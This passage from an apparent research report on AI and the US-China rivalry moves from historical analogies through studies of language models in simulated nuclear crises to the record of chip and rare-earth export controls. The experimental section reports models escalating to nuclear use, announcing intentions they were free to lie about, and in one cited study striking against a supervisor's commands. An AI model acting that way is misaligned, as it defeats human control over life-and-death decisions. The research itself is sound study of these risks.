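War on the Rocks' *Suicide is not a war-winning strategy* likens the British plan to the massive cyberattacks that some people imagine could win a war almost before it starts. The plan also resembles a cutoff of cloud computing. Washington could order American companies to stop serving foreign customers, but the companies would lose revenue and allied governments would protest, much as bankers and cotton growers did in 1914. Control of a hub is therefore less useful in practice than it looks on a map of the network, even if Lambert overstates how firmly Britain had adopted its plan.

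### The oil embargo of 1941

After 1918, Japanese army officers studied Germany's defeat. As the historian Michael Barnhart explains in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, they decided that Germany had the best army but lost because the British navy could stop its imports. Japan was even more vulnerable because it imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, which the Japanese navy regarded as the main enemy. The army tried to solve this by conquering land that had the resources Japan lacked, but its invasion of China in 1937 used up the supplies Japan already had.

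*Japan's Decision for War*, an American army history by Morton, traces the decision almost week by week. On July 2, 1941, Japan's leaders agreed to expand into Southeast Asia even if it led to war with Britain and the United States. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina later that month, and on July 26 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Without dollars, Japan could not buy American oil, and the British and Dutch supported the freeze. Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, the State Department official Dean Acheson turned the freeze into one, and Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser.

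The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. The head of Japan's economic planning board, who expected collapse within two years, urged an immediate decision for war or peace. Each month of talks used up oil that the fleet would need if the talks failed. On September 6 the leaders set an early October deadline for diplomacy. When it passed, the prime minister asked the army to compromise on withdrawing from China. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused, and replaced him as prime minister on October 18. The new government set another deadline and then extended it to November 29, but the fleet left for Hawaii on November 26.

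American officials knew how much Japan depended on imports, but they thought this would make it cautious, as liberal theories of trade predict. Barnhart says the prevailing view was that Japan would never risk an economically catastrophic war. According to a 1941 US State Department memorandum, Japan had become less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. Japan's army, however, took the realist view of the country's dependence on imports.

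Copeland's theory fits the case well, because Japan went to war when it no longer expected to get oil by trade. In his later book, Copeland also argues that Roosevelt kept up the pressure partly to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded. Nakagawa puts less weight on the embargo. He argues that Roosevelt reached a psychological point of no return when Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy in September 1940, and that the moment for bold action came when Germany attacked the Soviet Union. BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* reports that most historians dismiss the idea that Roosevelt tightened sanctions to provoke an attack.

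Morton's dates suggest that the embargo explains the timing of the war better than its cause. Japan had accepted the risk of war with the United States three weeks before the freeze. It could also have improved its trade prospects by leaving China, but its army would not consider that. Copeland's model treats the chance of future trade as something a state observes, but in 1941 that chance depended partly on what Japan was willing to give up.

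### Oil then, chips now

American controls on AI chips resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan in some respects but not in others. The investor Ray Dalio compared the two, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). A *Washington Examiner* opinion piece drew the same parallel and argued that the controls were justified but brought war closer.

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | Advanced chips for China |
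|---|---|---|
| Dependence | About 80 percent of imported oil came from the United States | The best AI chips are American designs, mostly made in Taiwan; Huawei makes weaker ones |
| Scope of the cutoff | Nearly all trade | Certain chips and the machines that make them |
| Effect on existing stocks | Ships and aircraft burn them up | Chips already in place keep working |
| Deadline | About 18 months at wartime rates | None that anyone can calculate |
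| Gain from conquest | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | Factories that need foreign machines and supplies |
| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Large arsenals on both sides |

Chip denial is much less dangerous than the oil embargo because it sets no deadline. If China lost all access to foreign chips tomorrow, it would still have its data centers, and its armed forces could fight as well next year as this year. It would fall behind gradually while its own chipmakers tried to catch up. But if Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI would arrive within two years and settle the contest for good, they might see a deadline in the loss of good chips, much as Nagano saw one in Japan's 18 months of oil.

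China also has less to gain from conquest than Japan did, because Japan could hope to take oil fields and pump the oil. If China captured Taiwan's chip factories, they would soon struggle without Dutch machines and foreign suppliers, so an attack would do more to deprive the United States of chips than to supply China.

Nuclear weapons are the largest difference between 1941 and today. Japan planned to fight a limited war by seizing territory, fortifying it and then negotiating. A Chinese leader could not be confident that a war with the United States would stay limited. Still, American officials in 1941 also believed that their opponent had too much to lose. Harrison notes in *Key issues in economic warfare* that the League of Nations had hoped to deter aggression by threatening blockade, but the threat worked only on smaller powers and failed on Italy and Japan.

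During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than four decades through a body called CoCom, and no war followed. ThePrint, an Indian news site, credits CoCom with cementing the West's technological lead. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to examine whether the controls on China are as powerful as their advocates claim. But the Soviet Union had never relied on Western supplies as Japan had relied on American oil, so CoCom withheld technology that Moscow wanted but was used to doing without. China's dependence is somewhere between theirs, since it built much of its AI industry on American chips.

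### Gaps that did not exist

At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past the crowd, circled out of sight and flew past again, and American observers counted them as new aircraft. American intelligence later predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. The United States, fearing a "bomber gap", built far more bombers than the Soviet Union had.

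A supposed "missile gap" followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. By some American estimates, the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union for intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States was far ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

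This mistake had consequences in Moscow. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly announced how large the American lead was. Soviet leaders had been exaggerating their missile strength and now realized that Washington knew. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to reduce the imbalance, though others emphasize protecting Cuba from an American invasion or the dispute over Berlin.

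The supposed bomber and missile gaps of the Cold War show how bad information can sustain a security dilemma. Satellites settled the argument over how many missile launchers the Soviets had because launchers are large and stand outdoors, but they could not settle a similar argument about what a rival's AI can do.

### Crises and false alarms

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and stopped ships from bringing more. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to end the crisis, and after thirteen days they reached a deal. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

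Some of the worst moments came from people neither leader fully controlled. On October 27 a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, another American spy plane strayed over Siberia. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

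In late September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. His reasoning drew on information that was not built into the warning system, which had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's related argument that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that the human officials avoided. They also note that the Soviet Union later partly automated its launch decisions with a system nicknamed "dead hand", a precedent that might appeal to a weaker state losing ground.

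Historians disagree about what happened in November 1983, when NATO practiced releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders knew they were watching an exercise and did not expect an attack. Commanders may well have taken precautions that their political leaders thought unnecessary. The episode is therefore good evidence that an exercise can cause an alert, but only weak evidence that the world came close to war.

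### Rules made after the scare

During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Eight months later, in June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". American and Soviet warships also kept harassing each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

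In 1972 the two governments also capped their numbers of missile launchers and nearly banned missile defenses, so that each side would remain able to retaliate. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles, with inspectors to check. These treaties depended on counting objects, whereas behavior was the subject of the agreement on incidents at sea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, would like the United States and China to adopt "a version of that for autonomous AI systems in peacetime", as he told Al Majalla for its January 2025 article *Can technology save a world hurtling toward disorder?* He doubted that they would agree to program restraint into AI systems that advise commanders, because a rival who knew about the restraint could exploit it in a crisis.

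### Deterrence, skill or luck

The threat of nuclear destruction best explains why Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a compromise. Skill helped make the compromise work, above all in keeping the deal over Turkey secret so that Kennedy could accept it. But luck, or at best good training, determined who was on duty when the satellites failed and who was aboard the submarine, and neither deterrence nor statesmanship did. So the Cold War supports the modest conclusion that deterrence makes leaders want to stop escalating but doesn't guarantee that they can.

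Kempkey and colleagues attribute the peace between the superpowers to direct communication, having hours to make decisions, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and enough distance between the superpowers and the forces they sponsored. Even so, they think the superpowers sometimes only barely managed the risk. AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make messages easier to fake, but it could also give them better warning and help them check what they are told.

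The Cold War provides very little evidence about interdependence, and 1914 is a closer match for that side of the present rivalry. Trade with the Soviet Union was rarely more than about 1 percent of American foreign trade, and the two countries shared no chip factories or cloud services. Neither could do the other much harm by stopping sales, so they had fewer economic quarrels than the United States and China have, and fewer economic reasons to settle them. An attack on one superpower's computers would not have shut down hospitals in the other.

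### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Some scholars think all these comparisons rest on a mistaken premise. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon. Horowitz had drawn the same comparison in 2018. A country gains from such a technology by using it well in many places, not by winning a race to have it, and its neighbors can gain too. Scharre added that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He did see a danger in competition, mainly that armed forces would rush unsafe systems into use for fear that rivals would do so first.

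In a 2023 *Time* article, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, objected to the arms race metaphor because an AI that nobody can control would endanger the winner as well as the loser.

Railways, like AI, were a general-purpose technology, and they still gave generals in 1914 a reason to hurry. They had carried grain and passengers for decades, spread to every great power and made Europe richer. Calling AI general-purpose is therefore only limited reassurance, since a technology that benefits everyone over fifty years can still give one side a military advantage for five. The comparison with electricity is also weaker for the most advanced models, which a handful of companies build in a few very large data centers.

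A false analogy can still drive policy, as the mistaken belief in a missile gap did. Rendall and colleagues note that a commission set up by Congress recommended in 2024 that the United States pursue AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The naval race has shaped American planning for China. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2010 think-tank report on AirSea Battle, a Pentagon concept developed largely in response to China's rise. The report quoted a 1907 British memorandum about the German threat and gave the standard interpretation of it. Katherine Epstein traces the standard account of British naval policy in those years to the historian Arthur Marder, who in 1938 spent less than a month in the Admiralty's record office and saw only what its staff chose to show him. Other historians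 had been rebutting that account since the 1970s.

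## Experiments: war games and simulated crises with people and with AI models

As far as is publicly known, no nuclear power has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. Researchers can simulate such crises with people or AI models making the decisions, and change one feature at a time to isolate its effect, which is rarely possible with historical cases. But human players know that nobody will die, and a model may only be following the incentives that the designers wrote into the game.

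### A hidden way into the enemy's command network

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to test how hacking might affect a nuclear crisis. The 580 players formed 115 teams and played in several countries and online. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a border region and then claimed the territory. In a second, harsher scenario, the neighbor had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

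The teams differed only in what the organizers told them about hacking. Some had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbor's nuclear command network that would stop the neighbor from launching its weapons. Some learned that the neighbor had an exploit against them. Others had both an exploit and this warning, or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Nuclear use, harsher scenario |
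|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the harsher one, about 9 percent did, and all of those teams had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six of those teams had only an exploit and three had both. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have one is less than 1 percent. The difference between six teams and three could easily be luck.

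The vulnerable teams became more careful, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected the opposite, that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would fire them early. The result supports Fearon's suggestion that a government will be less confident about fighting if it suspects intruders in its networks. Teams with an exploit were bolder. Among those with no vulnerability of their own, 45 percent used the exploit in the milder scenario and 82 percent in the harsher one. Some also planned air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbor's nuclear weapons.

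Some vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planning to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to respond to a successful attack on the command network with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had occurred, which meant a hacker could set off a nuclear war that no leader had decided to start.

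Schneider and colleagues attribute the boldness of the teams with exploits to overconfidence. But the organizers had told those teams that the exploit was very likely to work, so some of the confidence came from the briefing. The organizers made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, because if it had no effect, they could conclude that weaker ones wouldn't either. The game also had no live opponent, so its results don't indicate how the neighbor would have responded or whether the two sides would have kept escalating in response to each other. If AI makes it easier to find flaws in software, more governments will have such exploits or believe they do.

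*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized command networks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make inadvertent escalation more likely. In Schneider's game, a single exploit could disable the whole network, which fits the centralized case better.

Games about the AI race itself have been less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, teams run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. After 43 games, its facilitators reported in 2024 that racing was destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. Their observations can suggest dangers, but they had no comparison group with which to measure them.

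### Early tests of language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack).

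All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. They built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

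A model's score could rise without any violence. A peaceful action counted as −2, a nonviolent escalation as 12, a violent one as 28 and a nuclear one as 60, so it took six peaceful actions to cancel one nonviolent escalation. GPT-4 averaged almost 10 in the calm world without taking any violent actions. Rivera and colleagues also gave some countries the goal of changing the world order, which built conflict into even the calm world. They call their work a proof of concept.

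*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

None of this shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which simulated teams of six. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese maritime militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses it regardless of their advice, it misfires and kills some of the Chinese crews, and the teams choose a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the American crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

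The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, they could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points, so the models may have differed from the experts on more actions than the researchers detected.

All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the AI weapon for targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

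The simulated discussions were poor, with players making short speeches and rarely disagreeing, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions, so it is doubtful that the model could predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

### A tournament that rewarded escalation

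In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against each other as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and they were free to lie. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and showed the change only to the side that had made the original choice.

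At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, from symbolic gestures to surrender.

The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against a winner. The instructions also discouraged backing down. In one scenario, the models read that weakness would cause allies to defect. In another, they read that the side that struck first would probably survive while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Conceding was therefore poor play, so the tournament is better evidence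 that models will use nuclear weapons to win a game than that they would recommend using them to a government whose cities could be destroyed.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of six and never won. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it used them in all eight and won six. Payne suggests that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the certainty of defeat overcame this reluctance. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate their effects. Still, the result resembles Japan's decision for war in 1941, which was also made under a deadline.

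The other models did not predict the change. In earlier turns, GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it carried out, and they based their predictions on that pattern. Twice, Gemini predicted restraint on the turn in which GPT-5.2's attack became an all-out nuclear war.

### One model in different games

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests a single decision. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. A nuclear launch wins immediately, and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and wrote the prompt in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese.

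Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 percent of runs whatever the language or situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more sensitive to wording. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised that 40 percent to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in 37 percent. With 30 runs of each version, differences this large are not due to chance. A translator's choice of words, or one added sentence, can change what the model recommends.

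*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on scenarios that offered no reward for winning. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of a scenario five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

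Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 was tested in this study, Touchent's and Payne's, so its results across the three show how much a model's choices depend on the game.

| Study | What the game rewarded | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Escalating further than the opponent | 1 of 6 games |
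| Payne, with deadline | The same, with a fixed end | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Launching, which won at no risk | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a game lasting many turns offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, the same model could seem reckless or restrained depending on which study someone read.

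Jensen and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers were across five runs. All five agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation cases, and in 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The choice of country affected the answers more than dramatic wording did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. When the researchers let models answer a sample of the questions in their own words, a quarter of the answers about China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

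In that sample, models rejected all the listed options in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine several of them or attach conditions. Real diplomacy relies on such combinations, so a short list may make a model look blunter than it is. The benchmark includes no human answers for comparison and doesn't test what a model would do over several rounds.

None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026. Results have varied enough between model generations and between games that applying them to newer models would be a guess.

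### The line between a cyberattack and armed force

There is fairly good evidence that people treat hacking as less serious than bombing, so a crisis can include a good deal of hacking before anyone shoots. In a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than in response to other attacks that did the same damage. Schneider and colleagues also note that earlier case studies, experiments and war games found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

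The teams in their own game made a similar distinction when they were the attackers. In the milder scenario, most hoped to calm the crisis through diplomacy and sanctions, but 40 percent launched cyberattacks on military targets and 30 percent on civilian ones. Leaders who rule out bombing a power station may still be willing to shut it down with a cyberattack, so the distinction may protect countries from war while exposing their civilians to more hacking.

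This restraint probably has limits. The team that ordered nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack on its command network was worried about what the hackers might disable, even though they had used no bombs. Survey respondents also judge a cyberattack from a written description, whereas a president would hear from hospitals without power and might not know whether a second attack was coming.

It is unclear whether AI models also treat hacking as less serious than physical attack. The best available test is Rivera's comparison of simulations that began with a cyberattack and ones that began with an invasion. A model that treated hacking as less serious should have escalated less after the cyberattack. Claude 2 did, with an average score of 3.4 compared with 6.7 after the invasion. GPT-4 scored 11.8 in both, and the small differences for the other models could be chance. But the cyberattack and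 the invasion didn't do equal damage, and most models scored about the same when neither had happened, so the opening event may have had little effect on them. Neither Payne's list of 30 actions nor the five options in Jensen's benchmark include a cyberattack.

### AI advice in a real crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those people by summarizing intelligence, predicting an enemy's next move or drawing up the options a leader sees. Simulations with AI models matter to the rivalry between the United States and China mainly because both governments may turn to AI for this kind of help when they have only hours to decide.

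The two sides' advisers could make the same mistake. Suppose each adviser mistakes a defensive move for preparation to attack one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both governments misread each other in 1 crisis in 100, and at least one does in 19 in 100. If both use the same model and it always fails in the same situations, both misread each other in 10 crises in 100. The shared model is therefore ten times as dangerous if war requires both governments to misread each other, but it is safer if one misreading is enough to start a war, because a misreading then occurs in 10 crises in 100 rather than 19.

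Using the same model on both sides doesn't by itself make a crisis calmer or more violent. In Payne's tournament, a game between two copies of Claude became a nuclear war and ended on the seventh turn, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed. Washington and Beijing would probably use different models, though a Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs, a method called distillation, could pick up some of its tendencies. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behavior. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, Chinese models ranked first, second and last in how often they chose nuclear options.

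Inconsistent answers also let officials select the advice they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, an official who wants that advice and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once, and can then show the president only that answer. Asking many times and reporting every answer would instead show the president how much the model's advice varies.

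*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, warns that new technologies leave people less time to decide and give them more data to consider, and that people under pressure tend to fall back on mental shortcuts. They may also trust a machine because they assume it is less biased than a person. But a model has very few past nuclear crises to learn from, and rivals have a strong incentive to feed it false data.

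The same essay makes a case for AI advice. During a crisis, a model could sort through far more reports than a staff can read and pick out the few that show what the enemy is doing. This could correct the kind of misreading that led to the false alarms of the Cold War. Lamparth and colleagues warn against using models in place of human advisers, but they think a government could use models before a crisis to test thousands of scenarios for ways a harmless step might look like an attack. At that stage, there is time to check the models' suggestions and throw out the bad ones.

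AI models don't always predict the worst outcome when they analyze real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined models' assessments of a war as it unfolded that year. Their forecasts were not sensational, and over time the assessments focused less on great powers joining the fighting and more on damage to energy supplies, aviation and trade. The measured tone is reassuring, but the study doesn't show that a leader who read these assessments would have made better decisions.

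The experiments described here can't settle the argument, because they tested people alone or models alone, never a human decision-maker with an AI adviser. Whether a president accepts a model's reckless suggestion might depend on how careful or tired the president is. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for experimental war games in which people and machines work together under pressure. Researchers could give half the teams in such a game an AI adviser and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

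### From players to presidents

The 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider's harsher scenario can't be fairly compared with the 20 of 21 games that involved nuclear use in Payne's tournament. Schneider's teams made one plan for each scenario, with no score and no opponent, while Payne's models played for many turns under rules that rewarded escalation. The same kind of comparison would make the models in Jensen's benchmark look more peaceful than people. Of these studies, only Lamparth's gave people and models the same game, and it found both similarities and differences. It also cites research on war games at RAND in the 1950s, in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Those programs had little in common with language models, except that neither has anything to fear.

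Expert players are closer to real leaders than models are, but a three-hour game can't reproduce a week without sleep, a hostile legislature or responsibility for millions of lives. Players may be bolder than a president because nothing is at stake, or more cautious because colleagues are watching. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger, so a percentage from a game is not an estimate of the chance of war. Differences between groups of players are more informative because all the groups shared the same artificial setting, so the effect of the exploit in Schneider's game is more believable than the overall rate of nuclear use.

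Language models are trained on a great deal of text about crises, but no crisis has ever had consequences for them. The games with models also gave players little opportunity to make the kind of secret concession that helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Payne's scoring treated a concession as lost ground, and Jensen's five options did not include a private offer.

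## The record of economic coercion: chips, rare earths and Taiwan

Governments can keep crisis decisions secret, but they must publish export controls so that companies can comply. The economic contest between the United States and China has therefore left a detailed record, from the American chip controls of October 2022 to a trade truce that had about five weeks left in early December 2026.

### Move and countermove

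On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese-owned factories making fairly modern processors, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, could expect BIS to refuse a license. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls mainly on the grounds that China could use such chips to develop weapons and speed up military planning.

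Nvidia then stayed under the limit by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later, BIS dropped connection speed as a test and added a limit on performance for a given chip area. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), exporters would also need a license to sell to a Chinese company's branches anywhere in the world.

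China mostly answered with controls on minerals. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, battery makers use graphite, and rare earths go into the magnets of electric motors and missiles.

| American step | Chinese step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | July 3, 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | 269 |
| October 17, 2023: tighter chip controls | October 20, 2023: licenses for more graphite products | 3 |
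| December 2, 2024: limits on fast memory, 140 more companies listed | December 3, 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 |
| April 2, 2025: tariffs on most of the world | April 4, 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | 2 |
| September 29, 2025: controls extended to affiliates | October 9, 2025: rare-earth controls on foreign-made products | 10 |

The first interval is misleading, because the Netherlands had published its own limits on chipmaking machines three days before the gallium announcement. Short intervals suggest that from 2023 Beijing had measures ready and was waiting for an occasion to use them. They don't prove that one rule caused the next, since ministries may spend months drafting a rule.

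On September 29, 2025, the United States expanded the reach of its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Listed companies could previously buy through subsidiaries that were not on the list. The new Affiliates Rule extended the license requirement to any company at least half owned by listed ones (DLA Piper, 2025). It therefore covered a large number of companies that the list did not name.

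Ten days later China announced controls on foreign products containing "even traces" of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The threshold was 0.1 percent of the product's value, so a $10,000 machine containing $10 worth of Chinese material could need a Chinese license. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology. China's rules also provided for separate review of exports meant for making the most advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Donald Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1.

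### Nexperia: from a boardroom to car plants

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Cars use hundreds of them in lights, windows and brakes. Nexperia's owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too.

On September 30, 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A legal alert republished by Mondaq said the intervention was probably related to the American rule. Papers that an Amsterdam court released in October showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave for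 Nexperia to get an exemption from the controls.

On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia sent about 70 percent of its European-made chips to China to be encased and tested, so the ban stopped deliveries of those chips too. Honda halted production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and reduced production in the United States and Canada. In November it told investors that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) because of the shortage.

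Fortune (2025) reported that Beijing would let the Chinese plants resume shipments under the truce. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. By then, Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese packaging plant because, they said, it wasn't paying. The supply problem therefore outlasted the government measures that had started it.

A Japanese company's factory in Mexico had stopped production for lack of some of the cheapest chips on the market, partly because of an American rule aimed at advanced technology. The American, Dutch and Chinese governments had no reason to want this. Because the damage spread, carmakers and their governments had a strong interest in a settlement, and they got a partial one within weeks.

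### A truce that outlived its deadline

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China suspended the rare-earth rules it had announced on October 9 and agreed to issue general licenses for rare earths and other minerals, each of which would cover many shipments to American users. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called these licenses the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023.

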